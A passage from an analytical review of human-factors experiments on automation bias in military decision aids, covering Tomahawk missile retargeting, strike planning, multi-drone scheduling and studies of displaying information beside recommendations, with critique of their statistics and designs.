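In another sense, the participants saw too many failures. Someone who gets 40 wrong recommendations in 200 trials has reason to stay wary, as the icing pilots did. Averages over many failures are also weak evidence of how people respond to the first failure after a long run of success. The experiments could therefore understate the danger of a very reliable aid.

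Participants in the 2012 study were between 18 and 28 years old and had learned the selection rules that day. Their performance is therefore a fair test of how people use an aid for an unfamiliar task. It may not predict well how artillery officers would perform, because they would have a sense of which engagements look wrong before reading any numbers.

### The design advice

The 2007 paper advises designers who cannot guarantee fully reliable decision automation to provide information automation instead, or other tools that let users inspect and analyse the raw data. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo also recommend information automation, and they cite the results as support for their advice to keep decision automation at a moderate level in high-risk settings.

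The experiment gives little support for choosing a moderate level of decision automation. All three decision aids left the final choice to the participant, and accuracy fell sharply under all three when the advice was wrong. The single recommendation helped most when the advice was correct, so if wrong advice lowered accuracy by similar amounts under all three, it was a better choice than the ranked list or the list of three. A moderate level would be worth choosing only if it reduced the loss of accuracy from wrong advice, and the published summaries do not report that it did.

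The case for information automation is stronger than the case for decision aids, but it rests on the trials where the aid failed. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo write that performance is better with an information tool when automation is highly reliable yet imperfect. At 80 percent reliability, however, there are four correct trials for every wrong one, and performance on the correct trials was better with the decision aids. As with the icing displays, the choice depends on how large each aid's advantage is and how serious each kind of error is. The information aid's advantage on wrong trials was also clearest at 80 percent. At 60 percent, performance also suffered with the information aid, so an organisation with poor data could not count on it to protect its operators.

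The advice to let users inspect raw data goes beyond what the 2007 experiment tested, since no condition added the data to a recommendation. The "Information" button in the 2012 study did let participants inspect the data, and those who used it more when the advice was wrong also made fewer errors. But participants chose when to press it, so more careful people may have pressed it more and would have made fewer errors even without it. Testing whether the button helps would require giving it to only some participants. It would also help if the button showed the distances for rival pairs, so that participants who doubt the recommendation could find the right answer as well as reject the wrong one.

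## The Tomahawk retargeting experiment of Cummings and Guerlain

In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain report an experiment from the design of a control interface for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that a controller can redirect in flight. Sixty-four students each chose twice which missile to redirect, once from a table of data and once from a table that also ranked the missiles. They decided faster with the ranking, but fewer chose correctly when the ranking was wrong than when it was right.

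The ranking was added to the data, whereas the 2007 recommendation aids may have left out the distances, so missing data cannot explain the students' mistakes. The aid's error also had a different source than in 2007, since the data in the table were correct but the ranking was wrong because the software had left out a piece of intelligence.

### A job that did not exist yet

Earlier Tomahawks flew to a target that planners had fixed before launch, so the Navy had no controllers for missiles in flight. According to the abstract of *The tactical Tomahawk conundrum*, a paper on the design of the new system, this was a problem because designers usually begin by studying the people who already do a job.

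The Navy expected that a single strike might involve up to 128 missiles. It also wanted some of them to loiter, circling over an area until a controller sent them to an *emergent target*, one that appears while the strike is under way. Cummings and Guerlain give the example of a surface-to-air missile launcher whose position nobody knows until it starts transmitting. Besides fuel, warhead and arrival time, the controller then has to consider how long each missile could keep loitering, and how important the new target is compared with the one the missile would abandon.

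### Rules for the candidates, judgement for the choice

To decide which parts of this job to automate, Cummings and Guerlain used the *decision ladder*, a diagram that the engineer Jens Rasmussen introduced in 1976. It shows the steps between noticing that something has happened and acting on it, together with what a person knows after each step. One side of the ladder covers working out the situation, the top covers judgement, and the other side covers carrying out the decision. For retargeting, the steps are roughly these:

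1. The controller learns that a target has emerged.
2. The controller looks at which missiles are assigned to which targets.
3. The controller identifies the candidates, meaning the missiles that could hit the new target.
4. The controller compares the candidates and predicts what would follow from diverting each one, often going over them more than once.
5. The controller settles on a missile.
6. The controller works out the commands for retargeting and sends them.

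People do not always go through every step of the ladder. If a superior orders the use of a particular missile, the controller can go from the alert almost directly to step 5. Automation also creates shortcuts, and Cummings and Guerlain proposed using the ladder to find out what a person would no longer learn if software took over a step.

Step 3 follows rules about whether a missile has enough fuel to reach the target and whether its warhead is suitable. Checking 128 missiles this way would overwhelm a controller, and Cummings and Guerlain thought automating the search would not deprive the controller of knowledge needed later. They recommended at least level 7 on the ten-point scale, at which the software selects the candidates and then informs the controller.

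Step 4 is different because "best" has no fixed definition. One candidate might arrive sooner, while another would abandon a less important target. The right choice depends on how much the commander cares about each factor and on facts that may not be in the software. Cummings and Guerlain mention an intelligence forecast that another target will soon appear, and a missile whose communications are failing. They considered level 6 or higher unsuitable for this step and narrowed the options to level 1 or 2.

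One of their two examples is weaker, because software can receive a report on a missile's communications link and lower that missile's rank. A forecast of where the enemy will appear next is much harder to put into a formula, and someone would have to enter it during the strike. The case against ranking is therefore strongest where the controller often has information like this forecast.

The ladder also suggested how automation bias could arise. In the final step, the controller checks whether the chosen missile is the right one. If the software chooses the missile and the controller only has to approve it, the controller may reach this step without having compared the candidates, and so have little basis for rejecting the choice.

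### The matrix and the circles

Cummings and Guerlain tested the two options for step 4 with a *decision matrix*, which they drew in PowerPoint and printed on paper. Each row was a missile and each column a target, with the emergent target highlighted in red. A shaded cell marked the target a missile was already flying to. A time in parentheses meant that the missile could go to that target, and showed how long the controller had left to decide. An empty cell meant that the missile could not go to that target.

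The unranked version is an information aid. It leaves out the impossible pairings and calculates the deadlines, but it does not compare the candidates.

The other version added a circle beside each candidate missile for the emergent target. A black circle meant the best fit, a white circle meant a poor fit, and a partly filled circle meant something in between. An algorithm calculated the fit from the time to impact, the priorities already assigned to the missile and the target, and whether the missile could loiter and for how long. The circles made the matrix a recommendation aid, equivalent to low decision automation in the 2007 sensor-to-shooter experiment.

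The sample matrix in the manuscript has four missiles. Three are candidates for the emergent target, with ten, nine and six minutes left to decide. The labels of these three missiles and the emergent target share a letter that is missing from the fourth missile's label. This letter probably indicates the type of warhead.

The following choice uses those times, but the other details are invented.

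| Missile | Present target | Time left to decide | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low priority | 10 minutes | Black |
| B | Medium priority | 9 minutes | Half filled |
| C | High priority | 6 minutes | White |
| D | Medium priority | None (wrong warhead) | None |

An enemy launcher has begun transmitting. Based on the data in the table, A is clearly the best choice, because diverting it sacrifices only a low-priority target. But the controller has heard in a briefing that a second launcher will probably appear within half an hour, in an area that only A will still be able to reach. The controller should therefore send B, which sacrifices a medium-priority target but keeps A available for the second launcher.

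The forecast does not change the table. A still has enough fuel and ten minutes left, and its circle is still black. A controller who checked every number in the table would find no mistake, because the evidence against the ranking is only in the briefing.

The forecast makes the ranking wrong but leaves the table accurate, unlike the stale ammunition count in the artillery example. The experiment therefore included no wrong information and cannot show whether a wrong recommendation does more harm than wrong information. It tests the narrower but still practically important question of what happens when people have an accurate table and a ranking that omits something they know.

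The choice of B also depends on judgement, since a commander who doubted the forecast, or who needed B's present target destroyed, could reasonably send A. Cummings and Guerlain scored one answer as correct, and they do not give the wording of the intelligence. How clearly it ruled out the top-ranked missile matters, because a student who weighed a vague warning and decided not to act on it would have made a different kind of error from one who ignored it.

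### Sixty-four students, two choices each

The participants were University of Virginia undergraduates taking a course on human-machine interfaces. They trained for about an hour and a half, including six practice sessions, and then took a quiz on the symbols and on reading the matrix. Six of the 70 failed and did not continue.

Each of the remaining 64 students made two decisions about five minutes apart, one with the ranking and one without it. Cummings and Guerlain balanced the order so that practice would not favour either display. The students listened to a description of the scenario, saw a projected map of the missiles and targets, and circled their answer on a paper matrix while another student timed them with a stopwatch. Half of the students received intelligence that made the ranking incorrect.

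The ranking made decisions significantly faster (F(1,62) = 37.1, p < .001). The partial eta squared was .374, so the presence of the ranking accounted for about 37 percent of the variation in decision times that other effects in the analysis did not explain. This is a large effect, but the manuscript does not give the decision times, so it is unclear how many seconds the ranking saved.

Students given the incorrect ranking were not significantly slower than those given the correct one, whereas wrong advice did slow participants in the 2012 sensor-to-shooter study. The students may have accepted the ranking without noticing a conflict, or they may have worked out what the intelligence meant during the briefing, before they had to answer. With only 32 students in each half, the experiment could also have missed a modest delay.

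Accuracy did not differ significantly between decisions made with and without the ranking (p = .222). But half of the rankings were wrong, so correct rankings could have raised accuracy a lot while incorrect ones lowered it by the same amount.

When Cummings and Guerlain analyzed correct and incorrect rankings separately, they found more wrong answers with the incorrect ranking and reported the difference as significant (p = .024). The experiment is known as evidence of automation bias because of this result.

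### Did the wrong ranking cause the errors?

The reported p-value of .024 is doubtful because it seems to come from a test that does not suit the design. Cummings and Guerlain used the McNemar test, which compares two yes-or-no results from the same people. Among those whose two results differ, it tests whether more changed in one direction than in the other. This suits the comparison between ranking and no ranking, because every student made one decision of each kind. But the correct and incorrect rankings apparently went to different halves of the class, so no student had a result for both. Comparing separate groups requires a different test, such as a chi-square test of independence or Fisher's exact test.

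It is not obvious how to run a McNemar test on these data. Cummings and Guerlain say they chose it because the independent and dependent variables each had two values. They may have paired each student's ranking (correct or incorrect) with that student's answer (right or wrong). If so, the test compared the number of students who answered wrongly despite a correct ranking with the number who answered rightly despite an incorrect one. These numbers can differ considerably even if the ranking has no influence on the answer.

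Suppose that 24 of the 32 students in each half answered correctly. The ranking would have made no difference, but eight students would have answered incorrectly despite a correct ranking and 24 would have answered correctly despite an incorrect one. An exact McNemar test on those two numbers gives p = .007, but only because most students answered correctly.

The students with the incorrect ranking made more mistakes, and a suitable test might find the difference significant. If 26 of 32 students in one half and 18 of 32 in the other had answered correctly, an ordinary chi-square test would give a p-value of about .03. At similar accuracy, a gap of seven students instead of eight would give a p-value just above the usual threshold of .05.

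Even a valid test would not show what caused the difference, because the students with the incorrect ranking also had a harder problem. They had to remember the intelligence, work out what it meant for each missile and weigh it against the numbers in the matrix, while the other half could answer from the matrix alone. This extra work might have led to more mistakes even without any circles on the page.

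Suppose, again with invented figures, that unaided students solve the plain problem 90 percent of the time and the version with intelligence 65 percent of the time. Even if the circles had no effect, accuracy would still be 25 points lower in the half with the incorrect ranking. A researcher who looked only at the trials with circles would attribute all 25 points to the circles.

To rule this out, an experimenter would test some students with the ranking and some without it, both on the plain problem and on the problem with the intelligence. If the ranking did harm, students given both the intelligence and the ranking would do worse than those given only the intelligence. Each student did make one decision without the ranking, but the manuscript describes the intelligence only as part of the trial with the aid and reports no unaided accuracy for the same problem.

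There is also no count of how many students chose the missile with the black circle. With three candidates, a student could err by following the ranking or by misunderstanding the intelligence and choosing the remaining missile. Only following the ranking would be a commission error. Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that their test does not establish cause and effect, but conclude that the result suggests a bias and that designers should change the aid or leave it out.

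The experiment avoided one weakness of the sensor-to-shooter studies, the large number of wrong recommendations. Each student saw at most one wrong ranking in the test, with no earlier one to learn from. This is closer to what a controller faces when usually reliable software fails for the first time. But the students had no long record of correct rankings to make them trust the software, so the experiment does not reproduce the complacency that might develop over months of use.

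The paper format is another limitation. The times in the matrix did not count down, no missiles moved, and the students had no other task. Cummings and Guerlain defend the format by citing research that found similar usability results for paper and computer prototypes, but that research concerned web prototypes. It does not show that people rely on a printed circle as they would on a recommendation from a working weapon-control system.

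### Two accounts and a broader claim

Cummings also described the experiment in a 2004 conference paper, *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*. The conference paper and the manuscript describe the groups and the levels of automation differently, so the design in one may not match the statistics in the other.

The manuscript's own use of the levels is also confusing. It calls the matrix without circles level 1, at which the computer offers no assistance, although this matrix has already removed the impossible pairings and calculated the deadlines. It calls the matrix with circles level 2, at which the computer offers a complete set of alternatives, although the plain matrix does that too. Elsewhere it assigns level 4 to a recommendation of the best three missiles, which would be level 3 according to its own table. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human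 Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, put a filtered but unranked table for a different missile task at level 2.

In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) cites the conference paper to support the broader claim that automation bias is a particular problem where people need decision support in large problem spaces under time pressure, as in military command and control. That may well be true, but the retargeting experiment is weak evidence for it. The sample problem had only three candidates, and Cummings and Guerlain did not vary the size of the problem or the time available, so the experiment could not show whether either makes automation bias worse.

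### The interface without a ranking

After the experiment, Cummings and Guerlain decided that the next prototype would find the candidate missiles automatically but would not rank them. They planned to reconsider ranking after watching people use the prototype and learning how users chose a missile. Until then, they preferred the lowest level of automation for that choice, especially because the interface controlled a weapon.

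The accuracy results alone do not justify this decision. The ranking saved time and did not significantly reduce accuracy overall, even though it was wrong for half of the students. If a real ranking were wrong only occasionally, it might well improve accuracy on average. Whether to include it depends on how often controllers have relevant knowledge that the software lacks, and nobody could estimate that yet because the job did not exist.

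A better argument is that the deadlines in the sample matrix leave six to ten minutes for each candidate, so a controller with only one emergent target can probably take longer to compare three missiles. A faster decision would rarely change which missiles are available, but a wrong one could waste what Cummings and Guerlain call a million-dollar missile.

The argument weakens as the task grows. If several targets emerge together, time spent on one is time lost for the others. In a strike of 128 missiles, the automatic search might also leave dozens of candidates, and a controller would struggle to compare them all without some kind of ordering. The experiment tested the ranking on a small problem, where people needed it least. (Leaving the search to software has a risk of its own, since a mistake there could remove the right missile from view.)

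*The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes the working prototype, the Tactical Tomahawk interface for monitoring and retargeting (TTIMR). It had two screens. One showed the missiles and targets on a map, with a time bar for launch, impact and remaining fuel. The other held the decision matrix and a chat box where the controller received orders, questions and reports on the missiles' condition.

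### Tests of the working prototype

Forty-two Navy participants used the prototype in simulated strikes. When a target emerged, they had to redirect a missile according to rules of engagement and orders from superiors. Between these decisions, they monitored the missiles and answered questions in the chat box, such as how many targets had been destroyed or which missile could reach a given target soonest. Cummings measured workload by how long they took to answer and situation awareness by whether their answers were correct.

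Workload was higher during retargeting than during monitoring. As the number of missiles and the complexity of the scenario increased, workload rose and performance got worse. Cummings and colleagues report that performance and situation awareness were significantly poorer when participants controlled 16 missiles than when they controlled 8 or 12, whether a new target appeared every four minutes or every two. But the 2004 article reports no significant difference in situation awareness between levels of workload. Both can be true if "workload" in the article means how often targets appeared, not the number of missiles.

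If one person can manage about 12 missiles, a strike of 128 would need 11 controllers. Each controller would then have a short list of candidates, which makes an unranked matrix more practical, but the best missile for an emergent target might be assigned to another controller.

Cummings noticed that many participants kept answering chat messages while an urgent retargeting decision was waiting, even though their instructions repeatedly put retargeting first and chat last. She had not set out to study distraction, but she classified participants as "chatty" if they were still replying ten seconds after the retargeting alert. Chatty participants had lower overall scores for the speed and accuracy of their decisions (r = −0.292, p = .008).

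This correlation accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation in scores, and Cummings calls the analysis exploratory. The p-value is also closer to what about 82 observations would give than to what 42 would. A chart by Cummings and colleagues, apparently of the same experiment, shows 82 test sessions, so most participants seem to have contributed two. Two sessions from one person are not independent, and with 42 independent observations the same correlation would have a p-value of about .06.

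The distraction matters for choosing between the two kinds of aid because the students in the paper experiment had no other task. A controller answering messages has less time to compare missiles, which makes a ranking more useful. But the controller also has less time to notice that the ranking conflicts with an order or an intelligence report, and on this interface such a report could arrive through the same chat box. The prototype had no ranking, so the published results cannot show which effect would be larger.

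Jones and Guerlain (2004), in *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, tested whether the matrix was useful by having 42 University of Virginia students control 8, 12 or 16 missiles, either with the matrix or without it. According to their abstract, the results confirmed that the matrix was useful but did not confirm the earlier estimates of how many missiles one person could handle. The limit of about 12 is therefore uncertain, at least for people other than the Navy participants whose results first produced it.

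That experiment supports giving controllers the information aid, but it does not show that they are better off without a ranking added to it. Showing that would require adding the circles to the working prototype and testing it with and without them, using the same intelligence. None of these accounts describes such a test, so the design decision still rests on the paper experiment.

It is also unclear how much the work influenced the Navy's system. Rigsbee and Fitzpatrick (2012), in *User-Centered Design*, describe how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory helped redesign the Tomahawk control interface between 2004 and 2010. By then there were operators to study, and the designers interviewed dozens of sailors. They found that someone with 20 years of Tomahawk experience had very different views from a recent trainee, and they designed mainly for inexperienced operators. The designers'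 plans specified how to automate each part of the operators' work, but the details are classified, and Rigsbee and Fitzpatrick do not say whether the interface ranks missiles for retargeting.

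## Strike planning and drone scheduling under time pressure

The students in the Tomahawk experiment saw only one ranking and circled one missile. In two other experiments, Cummings and her colleagues at MIT had participants build or maintain a plan over several minutes, so they could use the software's help more than once and revise the result. In one, participants matched missiles to missions and could use an automated solver. In the other, each participant supervised four unmanned aircraft with one of four kinds of scheduling support.

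The two experiments show how people under time pressure use advice that is sound but incomplete. Neither included deliberately wrong advice, so neither measured how often people accept a bad recommendation.

### A solver on request

Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, tested whether people rely more on automation when they are short of time. Participants used StrikeView, an interface for planning a Tomahawk strike before launch, to pair missions with missiles on different ships. There were fewer missiles than missions.

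Each missile needed the navigation equipment and warhead type its mission required. Within those limits, participants had to cover the most important missions first, choose missiles with a high chance of hitting the target, and prefer ships due back in port soon.

Participants could make every match by hand, or select a criterion and have the solver produce a set of matches, which they could then change. The solver's matches always followed the rules on equipment and warheads, but it used only some of the other criteria, so its plan was usually not the best possible. The experimenters told participants this during training.

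Each participant planned two strikes and had five minutes for each, which pilot tests had shown to be a comfortable amount of time. In the low-pressure strike, nothing changed. In the high-pressure strike, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the order of mission priorities, leaving participants 90 seconds to revise the plan.

Eighteen people took part, mostly MIT students, but software faults made the data from two of them unusable. The researchers counted calls to the solver and scored each plan on how many missions it covered, weighted by priority, and on the other two criteria. They also logged mouse actions to see whether people changed how they worked.

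The odds of calling the solver were twice as high under high time pressure (95 percent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42, p = .01). If half of the participants had called it at least once in the low-pressure strike, doubled odds would mean that two thirds, rather than all of them, did so in the high-pressure one.

The scores did not differ significantly. Boussemart and colleagues suggest that the pressure may have been too mild to lower them, or that the extra help from the solver made up for it.

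There was also no significant change in how participants worked. Three sequences of actions covered about 85 percent of all interactions: browsing, evaluating and selecting; browsing, selecting and making a match by hand; and selecting a criterion, calling the solver and evaluating its matches. But most participants called the solver at most twice, so one more call would hardly change these counts. With only 16 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real change in strategy.

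### Did hurried participants hand over the decision?

The number of calls to the solver measures how often participants asked for a plan, but not how much of the plan they kept. The participant who scored best under high pressure trusted the solver and relied on it heavily. After the new orders arrived, this participant called the solver and then improved on its plan by changing the assignment of a pair of missiles.

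The new orders also gave participants a second problem to solve. Someone who always calls the solver once per plan would call it once in the low-pressure strike and twice in the high-pressure one, even with unlimited time. Boussemart and colleagues checked that the two strikes produced similar numbers of calls in the first three and a half minutes. This makes it unlikely that one was harder from the start, but it does not separate the effects of time pressure and having to plan again. Separating these effects would require giving some participants the same new orders with plenty of time left.

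Time pressure also seems to have kept some people from using the solver. Several said afterwards that they should have used it when the priorities changed, but had felt too rushed to think clearly. Others had refused to use it all along, because they did not know the algorithm or believed they could do better by hand. The experimenters had the impression that the new orders disrupted this second group most. This fits earlier research cited by Boussemart and colleagues, which shows that people under time pressure tend to stick with a familiar method even when it works poorly.

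The experiment therefore gives some evidence that people ask for more help when hurried, but very little that they stop judging the help they get. Practice probably matters too. Participants did better on their second strike, which suggests that their training was too short. Navy planners would know the task and the solver much better.

### Four aircraft and four kinds of support

*Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2007) reports the other experiment, in which one person supervised four unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs) attacking enemy air defences. The aircraft flew planned routes to 19 targets in 30 minutes. At each target, the operator had a 10-second window to arm the weapon, then 20 seconds to fire it. An operator who was busy with another aircraft could easily miss both windows. Operators also had to route the aircraft around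 threats, schedule damage assessments and answer questions in a chat box.

The table describes the four levels of support, following the longer account in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005). The numbers are the researchers' own ratings on the ten-point scale.

| Level | What the display provides | Who arms and fires |
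|---|---|---|
| Manual (1) | A text table of firing windows, expected arrival times and the next action due | Operator |
| Passive (2) | The same information as a colour-coded timeline of the next 15 minutes | Operator |
| Active (4) | The timeline, with highlighting where several aircraft will need attention at once, and a recommendation of which target to delay | Operator |
| Super-active (6) | The timeline without the highlighting or recommendations | Computer, with up to 30 seconds for the operator to veto |

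The manual and passive displays are both information aids. The active display adds more information (a forecast of busy periods) and a recommendation for dealing with those periods. The super-active version removes both additions and automates the firing instead, so it is not simply a stronger form of the active display.

The researchers randomly assigned three of the 12 participants to each level. Nine were active-duty officers or in officer training. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each participant completed a calm session with seven unexpected events and a busy one with 13, some of them less than a minute apart. These were events such as a new target or threat appearing, or an aircraft developing a fault and having to return to base.

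All four groups performed about equally well in the calm session. Scores were significantly lower in the busy session (F(1, 9.9) = 19.40, p = .001). The active group did worst, which was surprising because the researchers had designed the active display to reduce workload.

The publications differ on how clearly the active group did worse. The 2007 article reports that the active group scored significantly below all three other groups in the busy session, but the 2005 report found a significant difference only from the super-active group (p = .032). In *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management*, Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee compared the active group with the passive group alone (p = .027). The overall effect of the level of support was only marginal (p = .076), and its interaction with workload was not significant. Each group had three people,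 so one participant who coped badly could account for much of the difference.

### Situation awareness and cancelled strikes

Situation awareness was lower in the busy session, where the active group scored significantly below the super-active group (p = .034). Across both sessions, the super-active group understood the current situation best, though the overall effect of level on that measure was marginal (p = .084). The super-active group was no better than the others at predicting what would happen next.

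The 2007 article says that these last two results came from questions in the chat box. The 2005 report gives the same p-values for observers' ratings, and says the researchers dropped the chat scores because the two measures disagreed.

The observers' awareness ratings overlap with performance. They took into account how many targets the operator missed through lack of awareness, how long aircraft waited at targets for the same reason, how often aircraft took repeated hits in threat areas, and how many unexpected events the operator handled. A group that missed more targets would tend to get a lower awareness score, so the score cannot explain the misses. The super-active group also had an advantage on waiting time because the computer fired for it.

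Chat messages sometimes cancelled a strike, but the super-active software would still attack the target unless the operator intervened. This was the closest either experiment came to testing wrong output. Operators across all levels destroyed eight cancelled targets, seven in the busy session. Cummings and Mitchell interpret the super-active group's errors as a sign of automation bias. But the number of errors did not differ significantly between levels (p = .878), and the manual group, which had no software firing for it, made the most. Mitchell and colleagues report that super-active operators correctly cancelled 13 attacks, so they caught most of the cancellations.

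### Recommendations and requests for delay

Operators at every level could ask headquarters to move a target's firing time back. They could use this to save a target they were about to miss or to spread out their work. The chance of approval for a request made *t* seconds before the deadline was

1 − *e*^(−*t*/450).

The formula gives a request about a 12 percent chance of success at one minute, 49 percent at five minutes and 86 percent at 15 minutes. Operators did not know the formula, but they knew that early requests were more likely to succeed. Each reply took five seconds, and operators could ask again after a refusal.

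In the busy session, the active group made an average of 27 requests, compared with 5 to 16 in the other groups. The recommendations encouraged this because each one named a target to delay. A delay that resolved one conflict could also create another, which might lead to more requests.

In an invented example, aircraft 1 and 3 are both due to fire in ten minutes. The display highlights the overlap and recommends delaying aircraft 3's target. The operator asks for a delay, is refused, asks again and gets it, but aircraft 3 will now be late for its next target. While the operator tries to fix that, aircraft 2 reaches a target and the 30 seconds allowed for arming and firing run out. The recommended delay removed the overlap, but dealing with its effects led the operator to miss aircraft 2's target.

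Cummings, Mitchell and their co-authors argue that operators in the active group tried to perfect the whole schedule and neglected what was happening at the moment. The highlighting made overlaps 15 minutes away look as certain as those five minutes away, although the distant forecasts were less reliable. Operators also had no good rule for when to stop asking for a delay. In the busy session, the active group's aircraft spent more time than the super-active group's waiting while the operator dealt with another aircraft (p = .009), as this explanation would predict.

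Mitchell and colleagues suggest that operators kept asking because they overestimated their chances just before a deadline. Even so, if each request had an independent chance of approval, an operator who asked every five seconds during the last minute would succeed about 58 percent of the time. The bigger problem was that asking took up the full minute, leaving no attention for the other three aircraft.

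In the sensor-to-shooter task, accepting a wrong recommendation meant one bad choice, which didn't affect the next map. The drone operators could revise their choices, but every revision took time and changed the schedule they had to manage next. They could lose targets by working on good advice at the wrong moment, so counting how often they accepted wrong advice would miss much of the harm. Revision was easier in StrikeView because the solver produced a complete plan at once, and participants could stop there or make a few changes.

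### A display that showed the effects of a delay

The active display added both highlighting and recommendations, so the experiment cannot show which caused the trouble. Cummings and colleagues mainly blamed the highlighting and the lack of information about how a delay would affect the rest of the schedule. They redesigned the display and tested it with 15 new participants.

The new version marked overlaps with a plain dashed outline and added a small diagram for each aircraft that showed late arrivals and overlaps. Operators could tick a box beside a target to see what a delay would do before requesting it. One group saw the effects on only the aircraft involved, a second saw them on all four, and a third had just the timeline with the outlines.

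The group that saw the effects on one aircraft performed best in both calm and busy sessions (p = .004). Seeing the effects on all four gave a more complete picture but was no better than having no diagram. The group that saw all four also ticked and unticked the boxes more often, 18.2 times on average compared with 8.7, apparently because the combined effects were hard to work out.

The diagrams were information aids, so information aids can also take up an operator's time without improving the result. The best performers in this second experiment requested fewer delays (r = −.55) and concentrated on late arrivals (r = .55). A late arrival guaranteed a miss, whereas the operator would only be busy during an overlap.

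## Adding information to a recommendation

The drone operators did best when the display showed limited information about the effects of a delay. Designers of targeting aids face a similar choice about what to show beside a recommendation. Later experiments suggest that showing the relevant data, or the reasons for the advice, only partly succeeds in letting operators keep the speed of a recommendation and still catch its errors. The added information usually made people more accurate overall, but sometimes only because they accepted more of the correct advice. Reading it could also take more time than the recommendation saved.

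### Reconnaissance assets and the conditions behind the advice

In *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation*, Rovira, Cross and colleagues (2014) tested a recommendation aid with and without extra information. Participants had to rapidly retask ISR assets, the aircraft and other sensors that a military uses for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, by planning new routes for them. The researchers measured how much the assets covered and how long the replanning took.

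The experiment had 17 participants and three conditions: manual planning, a decision aid, and the same kind of aid with contextual information. Task demand was low or high, and the aid was correct 80 percent of the time. According to the abstract, the contextual information was the state of the factors that affect a recommendation's reliability. In an invented example, the aid routes a drone over a valley because its weather data show a clear sky, but the contextual display shows that the weather report is six hours old. The report's age gives the planner a reason to doubt the recommended route, though it does not show which route is best.

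Correct advice significantly improved coverage compared with manual planning. Performance fell when the advice was wrong, but the contextual information made up for some of the loss.

The abstract gives no averages and no result for response time, so it is unclear how large that benefit was or whether using the extra information slowed participants down. No condition offered the contextual information without a recommendation, so the experiment cannot show whether planners would have done better with the information alone.

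### Information and recommendations tested separately

In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested 142 students at the University of Western Australia and included information without a recommendation. They believed they were the first to separate the effects of information and recommendations, although Crocoll and Coury had done much the same with four groups in 1990.

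On each mission, a student chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send to a search area. A vehicle was better if it would arrive sooner, be harder to detect or use less fuel, and each mission weighted these three qualities differently. Conditions along a vehicle's route, such as traffic, could change its figures for these qualities. Students had 60 seconds to choose.

In an invented example, arrival time counts for 80 percent of the decision. Vehicle 1 would take 20 minutes and vehicle 2 would take 24, but traffic on vehicle 1's route adds eight minutes, so vehicle 2 is the better choice. Software that doesn't account for the traffic will recommend vehicle 1.

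All the students had a map with the raw data, including the vehicles' figures and the conditions on each route. One group of 46 had nothing else. A second group of 48 also saw bar graphs with the software's final score for each quality. A third group of 48 saw graphs that also showed how the software had reached those scores, with a symbol for each condition it had counted and the amount it had added or subtracted. In the example, both graphs would show 20 minutes for vehicle 1. The more detailed graph would have no traffic symbol, so a student who had noticed the traffic on the map could see that the software had left it out.

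Every student did 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. The recommendation was correct on 82.5 percent of missions. On the others, the software had missed or miscalculated a condition badly enough to rank the wrong vehicle first. It made smaller mistakes on a similar number of missions without changing which vehicle ranked first, so finding a mistake did not prove that the recommendation was wrong. The graphs in the block without recommendations contained the same kinds of mistakes.

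The table combines the two groups that had graphs. The figures for students with only the map are approximate, calculated from the published averages.

| Display | Correct choices | Time for a correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Map only | About 83% | About 14 s |
| Map and recommendation | About 85% | About 14 s |
| Map and graphs | 86% | 18.9 s |
| Map, graphs and recommendation | 91% | 17.0 s |

Averaged over all three groups, the recommendation raised accuracy from 85 to 89 percent (p < .001) and shortened correct decisions from 17.4 to 16.1 seconds (p = .004). It made no difference to workload, which students rated on a scale from 0 to 100.

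The graphs accounted for most of the added time and workload. Students with graphs took 17.8 seconds to make a correct decision, compared with 14.2 seconds for those without them (p < .001). In the block without recommendations, they also reported a higher workload (p = .02). Students took longer with the simpler graphs than with the detailed ones (19.9 seconds against 15.7) and rated their workload higher (59.3 against 52.9). Gegoff and colleagues think the symbols on the detailed graphs made them quick to read. The abstract's statement that more information led to faster decisions refers to this difference between the two kinds of graph. Both groups with graphs were slower on average than the group without any.

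The graphs improved accuracy significantly only when students also had a recommendation (p = .01). Gegoff and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because they expected people to study the information more closely when they had to make the decision themselves. But the interaction between information and recommendation was not significant (p = .28), so the experiment does not establish that information needs a recommendation to be useful. The evidence that the combination works well is stronger than the evidence that information alone does nothing.

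Accuracy was about six percentage points higher with the combined display than with a recommendation alone, but decisions took about three seconds longer. Information alone led to about the same accuracy as a recommendation alone, and decisions took nearly five seconds longer. These averages give a designer little reason to remove the recommendation and keep only the graphs.

### What the averages leave out

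Gegoff and colleagues' design was unusually well suited to comparing wrong information with wrong advice, because the same sort of miscalculation could produce misleading graphs in one block and misleading graphs with a wrong recommendation in the other. But the article's accuracy figures are averaged over missions with correct and incorrect output, so readers cannot tell from them whether wrong information or wrong advice did more harm.

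Students with the combined display would have scored 82.5 percent by always accepting the recommendation. They scored 91 percent, so they must have rejected nearly half of the wrong recommendations, even if they accepted every correct one. This means they did a good deal of checking.

Students with graphs may have checked the software's information partly because the experiment required them to. After each choice, they had three seconds to say whether the information had been accurate, and they then learned whether they were right. Students without graphs saw a blank screen. The groups with graphs had both more information and a reason to look for mistakes in it, and either could have helped them catch wrong advice. The extra task may also partly explain why they took longer. An operator who has to judge only the engagement might read the graphs faster and less carefully.

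The same judgements provide the evidence for the theory that people study information less closely when they have a recommendation. Students judged the graphs correctly on 94 percent of missions without a recommendation and 93 percent with one (p = .04). The difference is less than one mission in a block of 60, which is too small to explain much of a difference in performance.

Errors were also easier to correct than in a targeting task with many possible pairs, because a student who rejected one vehicle could only choose the other.

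### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

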